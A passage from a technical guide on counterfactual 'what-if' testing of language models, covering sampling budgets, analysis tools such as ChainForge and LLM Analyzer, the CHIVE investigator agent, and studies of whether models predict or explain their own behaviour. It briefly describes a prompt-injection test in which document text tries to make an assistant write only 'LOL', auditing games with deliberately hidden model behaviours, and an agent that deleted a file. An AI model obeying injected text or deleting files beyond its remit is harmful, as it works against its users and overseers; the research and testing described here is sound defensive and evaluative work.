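3. **Confirm.** Choose one edit and write down the prediction, the evaluator's wording and the number of replies. Draw 100 new prompts at random from the population the claim is about, and sample two replies to each version, or 400 queries. These can go in a batch too. If the effect is similar across prompts, the standard error is about 5 points.

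The three stages take 1,520 queries, which cost 54 dollars at the example's full prices, or 38 dollars if the first and last stages run as batches. Only the last 400 replies count towards the reported effect, and the analyst should take the replies for human labelling from those. If the effect is much smaller in the last stage than in the second, the earlier estimate was probably partly luck, or the edit works mainly on the 40 prompts that led to it. Running the edit again on those 40 prompts, with fresh replies, would show which explanation is right.

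## Interfaces that help people form and test hypotheses

The screening stage above starts with 12 ideas for edits. Analysts usually get such ideas from reading replies, so the way software arranges the replies affects what they notice.

### Editing one case

The simplest interface shows one case, lets the user change a value and runs the model again, as the What-If Tool does in its census example. This kind of interface suits hypotheses about a single input, such as "this person's capital gain decided the prediction".

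If the user doesn't know which value to change, the tool can find the most similar record in the dataset that received a different prediction and highlight where the two differ. If they differ only in capital gain and working hours, the user has two values to try. The tool can also plot one model's scores against another's. In a demonstration with 500 people from the census data, a neural network and a simpler linear model agreed on the people near the diagonal of the plot. The people far from the diagonal are the most interesting to edit, because the models disagree about them.

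Wexler and colleagues hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the What-If Tool. But users had to supply a trained model and a dataset, so most were students, data scientists and others with some experience of machine learning. With a closed language model, users wouldn't need to supply a model, because anyone with an account can test one. However, the search for the most similar case would still require a collection of prompts with known outcomes.

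### Crossing many prompts with many models

Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *ChainForge*, describe a free visual tool that has been public since 2023. The user connects boxes on a canvas. Some hold text, and others send prompts, score replies or draw charts. A prompt template contains gaps, and ChainForge fills them with every combination of the values the user enters. The number of replies is roughly

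$$P \times M \times N \times \max(1, C),$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts, $M$ the number of models, $N$ the number of replies to each prompt and $C$ the number of earlier conversations that the prompts continue.

In one example, a developer is building a writing assistant and worries that text in a user's document could hijack it. She enters three editing instructions and four attacks that try to make the model write only "LOL". Combining them gives 12 prompts, which she sends three times to each of four models, for 144 replies. A short script checks whether each reply begins with "LOL". Within 15 minutes, she has a chart showing that GPT-4 resists the attacks best, followed closely by GPT-3.5.

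A grid like this helps people form comparative hypotheses, such as that an attack works with only one of the instructions. But each combination of prompt and model has only three replies, and each model's overall rate comes from 36 replies to 12 related prompts. A small gap between models in the chart is therefore a good reason to run more queries but too little evidence for choosing a model.

ChainForge also stores replies and sends only new queries. This saves money during exploration, but a confirmation test still needs fresh replies to both prompts.

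### Three modes of use

Arawjo and colleagues watched 21 people use ChainForge in a lab for 75 minutes each, and interviewed eight people who had already used the tool or its code in their own work. They describe three modes of use. People often move through these modes in order but can also return to earlier ones.

In opportunistic exploration, people send a few prompts, read the replies and change something. One participant, a graduate student from Indonesia, asked several models in English and in Indonesian what share of Indonesian students go to university. GPT-3.5 gave a different figure in each language. After adding more models, she noticed that they mentioned Indonesia's statistics agency only when she asked in Indonesian, so she suspected that the language of the prompt affected which source the models used. She then asked for the agency's figures by name. GPT-3.5 and Claude refused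 in English but gave figures in Indonesian.

She had started with a question about accuracy and ended with a much more specific hypothesis. A few replies to one question couldn't establish it, but she now knew which variable to test.

When people have too many replies to read, they move to limited evaluation, which means writing a rough evaluator and plotting the scores. For example, a materials student asked GPT-4 how much each of four additives would increase a polymer's conductivity. The student used a language model to extract the number from each reply, and judged from the chart that the estimates were "roughly" right.

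In iterative refinement, people have mostly settled on their prompts and evaluator, and they make small adjustments. One interviewee kept changing a template until the chart showed that every reply had the required format. A template adjusted this way still needs a final test on new inputs.

About half of the lab participants never moved beyond exploration. Experience didn't always help. One participant who claimed expert knowledge of Python built a template, an evaluator and a chart, but ran only one prompt through them.

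### Letting a model propose the tests

ChainForge runs the tests that its users think of. AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, also suggests new ones. The user enters a few inputs, and a helper model writes more like them. The user removes the invalid ones, marks whether the target model passed or failed the rest, and sorts them into topics. The helper bases its next suggestions on those results. AdaTest suits hypotheses of the form "the model makes mistakes on this kind of text".

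*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) points out that users of AdaTest couldn't tell what the helper treated as similar and had little control over where it looked next. The extended version, AdaTest++, adds a box where users can ask for specific tests, such as sentences about friendship. It also shows the topics as a tree, with the number of passed and failed tests in each, so users can see which topics they have barely explored.

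To help less experienced users, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers audit a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. Each researcher had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. Some started from known weaknesses, such as sarcasm and negation. Others made the tests gradually harder. For example, one began with clearly positive and clearly negative statements, found no mistakes, and moved on to slightly positive ones. The team turned these strategies into prompt templates that users can select and edit.

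AdaTest++ also lets users mark a result as "Not Sure" and collects those cases in a separate folder. People's idea of what counts as a mistake often changes as they see more examples, so forcing them to choose between pass and fail can produce inconsistent labels. The folder would be useful in a what-if test before the analyst finalizes the evaluator's wording, because borderline replies show which distinctions the wording needs to define.

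Industry practitioners then used AdaTest++ to audit GPT-3's question answering and a Microsoft sentiment classifier. They found failures in 26 topics, some of which earlier audits had rarely reported. A topic shows where a model makes mistakes but doesn't explain them. If many of the failed sentences contain "not", the cause may be the negation, or it may be that those sentences are longer. The analyst can find out by rewriting them without "not" while keeping their meaning and length about the same.

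### Comparing replies side by side

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) starts from replies that the user already has. At Google, developers often have a judge model compare a new model's replies with those of an older one on hundreds or thousands of prompts. The resulting win rate shows which model the judge rates higher, but not why. Analysts could use the tool's display for a what-if test by loading one model's replies to the original and edited prompts.

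LLM Comparator shows the win rate for each category of prompt, such as coding or email writing. It groups the judge's reasons into themes, such as "is more concise", and counts how often each theme was a reason for preferring each side. It also lists phrases of up to seven words that one side uses much more than the other. In one example, "Here's an example" appears 150 times in one model's replies and 3 times in the other's. Users can add their own measures, for instance by writing a short script that counts words or detects bulleted lists.

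The phrase list is especially useful when the analyst has no idea what an edit might change, because it doesn't require a yes/no question. The themes need more caution, because they depend on what the judge wrote and the tool summarises only the reasons on the winning side. If four of six ratings favour one reply, the summary leaves out the reasons behind the other two.

### Asking questions in dialogue

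*LLMCheckup* (2024) presents an interface for asking a model in ordinary language about its own behaviour. In one conversation, the user asks why the model gave an answer, and the model writes a justification. The system then suggests looking at a score for each word, but the user instead asks for a paraphrase of the question, which they can test as a new input.

Dialogue makes it easy to ask follow-up questions. But some of LLMCheckup's methods need access to the model's internals, so they won't work on a closed model. The model's justification, like a reasoning summary, is only a source of hypotheses to test.

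The model under study also translates the user's request into a command, and it may do so incorrectly. Gathani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the three features that most influence a prediction. A system could misinterpret "top three" and produce a convincing chart of the three least influential features. They propose translating each request into a structured specification that the user can check before the analysis runs. The example shows how this safeguard would work, but they did not measure how often such errors occur or how often users would catch them.

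### LLM Analyzer, step by step

Cheng and colleagues built LLM Analyzer to answer all four kinds of question from the XAI Question Bank: "why", "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this". They demonstrate it with a hypothetical trainee doctor who wants to know whether GPT-3.5 recommended nitrofurantoin for the right reasons.

Emma enters the exam question and marks the answer options as fixed, so the tool edits only the description of the patient. She then defines the evaluator as CONTAIN("Nitrofurantoin"), which counts any reply that includes the word. Other operators check whether a reply starts with or equals a given text. For open-ended replies, a language model can judge whether they imply, contradict or mean the same as a statement.

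The grammar-based algorithm divides the description into 26 segments, which appear as a nested list. Emma merges the less informative ones, such as a remark that the patient otherwise feels well, into the segments they depend on. This leaves 14 segments and makes the results easier to read.

After the user clicks "Run", the tool samples five replies to each variant and shows the results in a table with a row for each variant and a column for each segment. Coloured cells mark the segments that a variant keeps, and each row also shows the share of replies that mentioned nitrofurantoin. Cheng and colleagues first listed the variants as plain text, but long ones were hard to compare.

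The column headings show KernelSHAP attribution scores. Red means keeping the segment tends to raise the behaviour rate, and blue means keeping it tends to lower the rate. "Burning upon urination" and two other segments have the highest scores, and "Pregnant" and "at 22 weeks gestation" are also noticeably red. These scores fit Emma's medical knowledge, since the burning suggests an infection and the pregnancy limits which drugs are safe.

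Next, Emma selects "at 22 weeks gestation" and "burning upon urination" and groups the rows by which of the two segments they contain. A box plot shows the spread of behaviour rates in each group. In the group with both segments, the plot shows the 20 exceptions described earlier, where the rate was below 50%. She drags the cursor across the low end of the plot to display only those variants. After reading them, she suspects that the model may choose another drug when the description omits "despite taking cranberry extract".

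She needs to collect new replies for these exceptions before she relies on them. With five replies each, a variant whose true rate is 80% will fall below half about 6% of the time. Among 350 such variants, about 20 would look like exceptions by chance.

Finally, Emma replaces 22 weeks with 30 and 38, leaving out the other sentences for simplicity. According to Cheng and colleagues, patients shouldn't take nitrofurantoin from 37 weeks of pregnancy. At 38 weeks the rate falls below 50% in most variants, so the model responds to the stage. But in some it stays above 50%, which suggests the model may still recommend the drug when it is unsafe.

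The evaluator could make this danger look greater than it is, because a reply that warned against nitrofurantoin at 38 weeks and chose another drug would still contain the word. Emma could read the replies, or use an evaluator that checks which drug each reply chose. The problem is more likely at 38 weeks than at 22, because there is then a reason to mention the drug as a bad choice.

### What eight users thought of it

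Cheng and colleagues tested LLM Analyzer with eight people recruited through a university mailing list. All had used language models, and seven were familiar with methods for explaining models' predictions. After a demonstration, they had 20 minutes to examine one GPT-3.5 answer.

The question was which Canadian actor starred in a film released on 14 June 2011. To answer "Donald Sutherland", the model had to combine three facts from the text: the film's release date, his role in it and his nationality. An added instruction was to reply "I don't know" if the text didn't contain enough information. Afterwards, the participants rated the tool out of 5.

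| Aspect | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Useful for "what if" questions | 4.62 |
| Useful for "how to be that" questions | 4.38 |
| Easy to use | 4.12 |
| Easy to learn | 3.88 |
| Useful for "why" questions | 3.75 |
| Useful for "how to still be this" questions | 3.62 |
| Confidence in using it | 3.50 |

The ratings follow the amount of work each question requires. For a "what if" question, the user finds one variant and reads the result. To find out how to get a different answer, nearly all participants filtered for variants that changed the outcome and sorted them by length to find the smallest edit. There is no such shortcut for finding out how far the text can change without changing the answer. One participant said there were too many combinations to reach a clear conclusion.

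All eight first used the colours in the column headings to identify the most influential segments. They also kept returning to the text of individual variants to check what a row of coloured cells meant.

The study shows that people could use the tool and liked it, but it does not show that the tool led them to correct conclusions. No one used another tool for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues did not score the participants' conclusions. With eight people and one question, even the ranking of the ratings is uncertain. Six researchers who tried the tool in separate interviews also responded well, but they too only gave opinions.

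The researchers could have scored the conclusions by asking participants to predict the effects of new edits, then running those edits to see who was right. Comparing the conclusions with the three facts alone wouldn't have been enough, because a model may depend on text that a person would consider irrelevant. One participant found that removing two apparently irrelevant segments led to a wrong answer.

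### Editing an agent's transcript

ChainForge can continue stored conversations and compare the results. One researcher interviewed by Cheng and colleagues wanted LLM Analyzer to handle multi-turn conversations. An early edit to an agent's transcript can create contradictions later in the transcript, and neither design deals with this.

An interface for what-if testing would need to find later messages that mention the edited information, offer to correct or regenerate them, and report any stored reasoning that the API dropped. If it replays tool calls, it also has to run them in a fresh copy of the original environment so that one run can't affect the next.

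Regenerated runs diverge, so comparing two complete transcripts side by side isn't much help. In the earlier example of the agent that deleted a file, the interface could run the original and edited versions 20 times each and show what share of the runs had reached certain events, such as opening the folder, by each turn. If 18 of the original runs but only 4 of the edited ones had opened the folder by the third turn, the analyst would know to look at the second and third turns for the next hypothesis.

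### The operations these tools share

Gathani and colleagues' PRAXA grammar provides a common vocabulary for these designs. They collected 141 publications, excluded seven surveys, and analysed the remaining 134 in depth, finding six recurring pairs of user actions and system responses.

| User's action | System's response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: choose a subset | Transform: filter the data | Show only coding prompts in LLM Comparator |
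| Derive: define a new variable | Expand: add it to the data | Count the words in each reply |
| Perturb: change an input or setting | Rerun the model | Replace 22 weeks with 38 in LLM Analyzer |
| Constrain: set a goal or limits | Optimise: search for inputs that meet it | Find the smallest edit that changes an answer |
| Reweight: change how much each input counts | Retrain the model | Not possible with a closed model |
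| Compare: put several outcomes side by side | Generate the set of scenarios | Cross prompts with models in ChainForge |

When the user only wants to know how much each input affects the output, the system calculates importance scores instead of retraining the model. LLM Analyzer shows these scores as colours, and the method works with closed models.

In 49% of the publications, users could change an input and watch the result, while in 17% they could set a goal and have the system search for a way to reach it. Gathani and colleagues suggest that changing inputs may be more common because it is easier to build and evaluate. Most systems stopped after one action and one response, although real analyses usually take several steps. None could take the result of a goal search and directly test how sensitive it was to further changes.

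That combination would be valuable for prompts. A search might find that changing two words reverses an answer. The interface could then automatically test paraphrases of the edited prompt and make the same edit in other prompts, which would show whether the analyst had found a general cause or an effect specific to that wording. LLM Analyzer partly supports this, because Emma can move from scores to groups to replacements in one tool, but she has to choose and set up each step herself.

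### Which features lead to better hypotheses

The published studies give only indirect evidence on this. Arawjo and colleagues say they found no established tool with the same set of features as ChainForge to compare it with, and they recommend controlled experiments on parts of the interface.

The clearest hint is that seeing the same replies in more than one view helps people form hypotheses. In one task, participants wrote several instructions for making an email more professional, read the results and then plotted their lengths. The plot gave two participants ideas that they hadn't got from reading alone. One saw that an extra instruction about format had made the emails longer, and that asking for concise wording had made their length more consistent. The other preferred the text produced by one prompt but noticed that a different prompt gave more consistent results, so he wanted to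 combine the two prompts.

Participants didn't agree when they had more information, however. All 21 saw the same replies from three models and received the same two criteria, yet eight chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. They often noticed the same features but valued them differently. One liked PaLM 2's long emails, while another rejected the model because of them. This is another reason to define the behaviour precisely in a what-if test. Two analysts can agree that an edit makes emails longer even if they disagree about whether that is an improvement.

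The count of 26 topics in the AdaTest++ study comes closer to measuring discovery, but it reflects the use of the whole tool. It can't show whether the templates, the tree or the free-form requests contributed most, or how many topics the same people would have found without them.

Fifteen of the 21 participants in ChainForge's lab study said using it had affected their understanding of AI. They may have learned something true, or they may have become more confident in a mistaken idea. One participant said she had lost trust in AI, which could be a reasonable response to the errors she saw or an overreaction to a few of them.

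A better experiment would give two groups the same time and number of queries, but give only one group the feature being tested, such as attribution colours. Participants would write down their hypotheses and predict the effects of 20 new edits. The researchers would then run the edits and compare how many distinct hypotheses and correct predictions each group produced. Both measures matter because a feature could help people think of more causes without helping them reject the wrong ones.

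### Looking for confirmation

One participant in Kahng and colleagues' study noticed that their new model had answered a coding question with code alone, while the older model had also included an explanation. They suspected a recent change to their model. They filtered the table for coding prompts, quickly found several similar cases, and saw that the older model was favoured much more often on the theme "Provide clear explanations".

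The theme count is useful evidence because it includes both models. The extra examples are much weaker evidence. Suppose that, across 200 coding prompts, only the older model includes an explanation in 40 cases, and only the new model does in 35. Someone looking for explanations the new model left out will easily find several examples and may never see the reverse, although the two models omit explanations almost equally often. Neither check tests the suspected cause. To do that, the participant would have to compare versions of the new model with and without the change.

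Another participant hid the judge's scores and predicted them before looking, which helped reveal disagreements with the judge that might have been missed if the scores had been visible from the start. An interface could build in the same habit by hiding which prompt produced each reply until the analyst has labelled it, and by asking for a prediction before showing the result of an edit.

People also tend to stay close to their first idea. In ChainForge's email task, 13 of the 21 participants wrote only small variations on the supplied instruction. Arawjo and colleagues warn that users often start refining the first prompt they try instead of exploring different ones. AdaTest++'s templates address this by offering strategies the user may not have considered, and its tree shows which topics have few tests.

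Filters can help an analyst look for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it. Five of LLM Analyzer's users filtered for variants that contained what they thought was enough information, or that lacked something they thought was necessary. If an analyst thinks the film's release date is necessary for a correct answer, for example, the most useful variants are those that omit it, because a correct answer to one would count against the hypothesis. The interface could automatically display the variants that do this.

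### Misreading attribution scores

All eight of LLM Analyzer's users started with the Shapley values, but two had difficulty interpreting them. A dark red heading can suggest that removing the segment would change the answer. In the earlier invented example, "pregnant" had a positive score, but removing it would not change the answer. Grouping the variants by "pregnant" and "22 weeks gestation" would correct this mistake by showing the rates with both phrases, either one alone, or neither.

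Sensible scores can also make a model's reasoning look better than it is. The colours in Emma's table matched her medical knowledge, but she had to change 22 weeks to 38 to discover that the model might recommend an unsafe drug. The score for "at 22 weeks gestation" measures the effect of including that phrase, not how the model would respond to a different number.

The colours don't show uncertainty either. An interface could fade the scores that might be due to chance, or show an interval when the user points at a heading. It could also put two examples beside each score, one with the segment and one without, and give the behaviour rate for each. One researcher who tried LLM Analyzer said scores alone weren't enough to make decisions and that the concrete examples helped.

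### Too much to look at

A tool that makes it easy to run hundreds of variants also gives the analyst hundreds of results to read. Two ChainForge users called this the "multiverse problem". One LLM Analyzer user felt overwhelmed by the table, though grouping helped, and another needed an explanation of the box plots.

Most of the remedies show less at first. LLM Analyzer lets users merge segments and collapse rows into groups, LLM Comparator condenses long explanations into short lists, and ChainForge hides most replies until the user opens a group. Each summary can also hide the exception that would have led to a better hypothesis, so the user needs a quick way back to the full text. Before LLM Comparator, Google's developers often had to switch between a spreadsheet for individual replies and separate code for the totals. Connecting individual replies to the totals was one of the tool's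 main design goals.

Cheng and colleagues recommend that future tools suggest what to do next, since every additional option gives the user another decision to make. Deciding how much to suggest is difficult. Rastogi and colleagues extended AdaTest partly because the helper model's suggestions soon determined the direction of the audit and left the person too little control. Users can question a suggested edit more easily if the interface gives the reason for it and offers at least one other edit that tests a different explanation.

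## Agents that run the tests, and models that predict their own answers

An investigator agent is a language model that proposes hypotheses, edits prompts and runs what-if tests on the target model. It also chooses among possible edits and reads the results, which a person must do when a tool only suggests edits.

### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues built, also finds the behaviours to investigate. It has four steps:

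1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the replies to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour is, from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the replies. Opus also writes the yes/no question that measures the behaviour rate from then on.
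3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, some to support its explanation and others to rule out alternatives, and then writes a report.
4. **Verify.** A judge reads the experiments and scores how well they support the explanation, from 1 to 10. For evaluation data, CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps investigations that reach 8.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had tools for looking up information about the streaming site Twitch. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default to an invented name stopped the behaviour, so Gemma had been copying the original default.

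The judge in the fourth step is independent only in that it is a separate request. It is the same model as the investigator, Opus 4.6, so it may miss the same errors.

Screening took the most manual work. With only a written scoring guide, Opus kept flagging dull and repetitive behaviours, so the researchers reviewed its choices many times and built a pool of 185 examples to show the model. An analyst interested in one type of behaviour, such as sycophancy, could rewrite the screening instructions without changing the other steps.

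### Why measured outcomes count for more than explanations

Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured behaviour rates. Karvonen and colleagues use only the rates as correct answers in their evaluations, because an explanation can be partly wrong or leave out an important cause. In the randomNum report, for example, the agent concluded that Gemma was not avoiding pointing out a bug, although asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the error rate from 87% to 43%. Readers can disagree about what that drop means, but the rates depend on the evaluator's yes/no judgements, not on the agent's interpretation.

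The researchers turn the rates into claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". The cut-offs of 50 and 15 points mentioned earlier determine which claims count as true or false. Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and two false ones. The false claims are hard to spot because the agent thought those edits were worth trying.

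Three filters then remove unsuitable claims. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 survived.

- A judge model rates how concrete the proposed cause is and drops vague ones. This filter, together with balancing true and false claims, removed most of the 3,139.
- Another agent receives a description of the edit, such as "remove this character from the story", writes its own version and checks that the result is the same. About 90% of claims pass.
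- A judge model drops edits that changed more than one thing, which removes about another 10%.

Analysts who work by hand can copy the second filter by describing an edit to a colleague, who then writes their own version without seeing the edited text. If the colleague's version has no effect, the original result probably depended on the exact wording.

### What an investigation costs

The table gives the average cost of Opus calls per investigation. The cheaper version, which the researchers used to produce training data, runs fewer experiments, samples 10 replies instead of 30 and uses one judge score instead of five.

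| Step | Evaluation data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| Investigation | $0.96 | $0.70 |
| Verification | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Total | about $1.90 | about $0.90 |

These figures leave out the target model's replies, which the researchers generated on their own servers. An analyst testing a closed model would have to buy them. An evaluation run samples 4,714 prompts 30 times each, or about 80 replies per investigation. The 10 to 15 experiments add another 300 to 450. At 1 cent per 500-token reply, the price in the earlier cost example, the target's output alone would cost about $4 to $5 per investigation, more than twice as much as the agent.

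Karvonen and colleagues also report that cheaper investigators, such as the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B, produce successful investigations for less than 10% of what Opus costs. They don't give the cost of their Qwen run because they hosted the model themselves. For a closed target at the prices above, switching to one of these investigators would reduce the total cost by only about a quarter. Sampling fewer replies per experiment would save more.

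### Asking a model to change its own answer

A what-if test would take much less work if the analyst could ask the target model what it would do and trust the answer. To check whether a model predicts its answers reliably, the analyst can ask it to edit a prompt so that its answer would change, then send it the edited prompt in a new conversation.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven open-weight models. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, but it answered 26 when it solved the revised problem.

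When the models edited film reviews to reverse their own verdict on whether the review was positive, 42% to 99% of the edits worked, depending on the model. For maths problems, only 0% to 13% did. But a maths edit had to change the answer to one exact number, so the Llama example counts as a failure even though the answer changed. The low figures show how rarely the models could produce a particular answer, not how often they could change the one they had.

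The new conversation is essential. When the earlier exchange stayed in the context, Gemma 2 27B's success rate on the maths problems rose from 6% to 85%, probably because the context included the answer it was supposed to reach.

Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to first identify the important words made its edits smaller and more like the ones people would choose, but fewer of them changed its answer.

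A successful edit can also be uninformative. Rewriting a whole review from praise to complaint will change the verdict without showing which words the model relied on. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this with tasks small enough to test every possible input. In one, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, which made 1,920 combinations. The researchers had the model's answer to every combination, so they could find the smallest change that would reverse any prediction.

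They tested seven models, including the closed models GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the models were asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, 97% of their edits on the income task worked, but the edits were usually much larger than necessary. On a similar task about house prices, o3 often raised every feature to its maximum to make a house expensive. When the models were asked for the smallest change, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%, because most edits were too small. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest working edit about 15% of the time.

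Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, at least for the strongest models. Given four options, o3 always identified the one closest to the original. In the 30 reasoning traces the researchers read from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never considered what it would itself answer and wrote about the decision boundary as if it were another model's. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

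An analyst can still ask the target model for edits to test, since one query may produce a good idea.

### Whether self-explanations help predict behaviour

A model's explanation of its reply could be useful even if the model can't design a good edit. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset. Later studies measure usefulness by comparing how well an observer, with and without the explanation, can predict the model's reply to a changed prompt.

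Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest possible rise, so an increase from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar records about patients, employees and other subjects. Five other language models made the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points.

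The researchers also gave the observers explanations by a model from another family that had reached the same answer. The gains were only 1.7 to 4.3 points lower, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. The difference still suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. An analyst who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again, and would have missed the effect of gender.

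Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that a model's explanations helped both people and judge models predict its answers to yes/no general knowledge questions. Average accuracy rose by 30 to 32 points for a weaker judge and 15 to 16 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may have come from the judges declining to answer less often. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 41% on one set of questions, below chance, apparently because it could decline to answer.

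Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for the behaviours that CHIVE discovered. Explanations by the original Qwen models didn't help any of the five observer models, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. They suggest that the type of task may account for the disagreement. A patient record has a few features, so an explanation that names two of them covers many possible edits. A long prompt can contain dozens of possible causes, and the explanation may not mention any that the edit changes. Analysts usually run what-if tests on puzzling replies to long prompts, so the negative result is more relevant to them.

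Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 for a story, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies and mentioned in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 replies.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations vary from run to run, so a single one is weak evidence. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make the model's answers less accurate. An analyst should therefore collect the answer first, then ask for an explanation several times and test the causes that keep coming up.

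### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also tried to train models to predict their own behaviour better. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, described an edit and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. They trained the model to give the yes-or-no answer that matched the measured outcome. They used about 37,000 claims about the model's own behaviour for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B.

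They then tested both models on a task outside their training. Each prompt contained a hint, such as the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. Half the correct answers were yes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy calculated from the published true and false positive rates. It includes Opus 4.8 as an untrained outside observer.

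| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its answer would change, while Qwen3.5-397B rarely did. After training, the larger model still predicted a change too rarely. On the opinion test, it identified only 11% of the cases in which the hint had affected its answer.

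Training also substantially improved both models on new CHIVE investigations, including some that used a different source of prompts. In every set, their AUROC came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the transcript. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations described specific effects confidently but were often wrong, so they misled strong observers, although they helped weak ones.

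The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. However, they cite a study by Li and colleagues that found a self-prediction advantage in the same two models on hints alone, so the question remains open.

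Most outside analysts can't train a closed model this way, because they can't change its weights. If a provider offers fine-tuning, the customer gets a separate version of the model, and the training may alter the behaviour under study. The provider could add such training at the end of development. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, a penalty for departing from the original model kept the trained model's behaviour on ordinary prompts almost unchanged.

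The Qwen and Llama result suggests that outsiders could instead train an open-weight model on the closed model's measured outcomes. But that takes a lot of data. The Qwen3-8B run used 28,330 investigations, and the Opus calls alone cost about $26,000.

For most analysts, the cheaper option is to show a strong model the transcript and ask it which edits are likely to matter. On the Gemma claims, Opus 4.8 was right about 73% of the time when an edit changed the behaviour and 74% of the time when it didn't. Suppose an analyst has 20 ideas for edits, of which 4 would work. At those rates, Opus would pick out about 3 of the 4 and about 4 of the other 16. Testing only those 7 saves 13 batches of 30 replies but misses one real effect. The predictions can help an analyst decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

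### What internal tools add

Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading activations did not improve predictions. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. On the Gemma claims, Opus 4.8's AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

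In the Twitch example, the tool misled Opus. At the word "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, the natural-language autoencoder described lists of famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name, and wrongly predicted that changing the default setting would make no difference. With only the transcript, it had leaned towards the correct answer. In another case, the tool's output showed that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation of a piece of code, and Opus correctly predicted that removing the surrounding code wouldn't matter. Gains and losses like these roughly cancelled out.

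The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues cite three examples: *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) and *AuditBench* (2026). They attribute the difference to how the behaviour gets into the model. If a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, the word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can find it by looking for concepts unrelated to the conversation.

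In a CHIVE investigation, the cause is in the prompt and the behaviour is in the reply, so only the link between them is unknown. The natural-language autoencoder's output included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Results from the auditing games may also overstate how well the tools work elsewhere, because they can vary considerably with how researchers implant the behaviour.

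The predictors in this experiment could not run the edited prompts, because that would have given them the answer, and they could not alter activations. The experiment therefore compared reading a transcript alone with reading both the transcript and the activations. It did not compare inference-only access with full access. An analyst with an API could have settled each claim by sampling replies to the edited prompt.

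### The case for each kind of access

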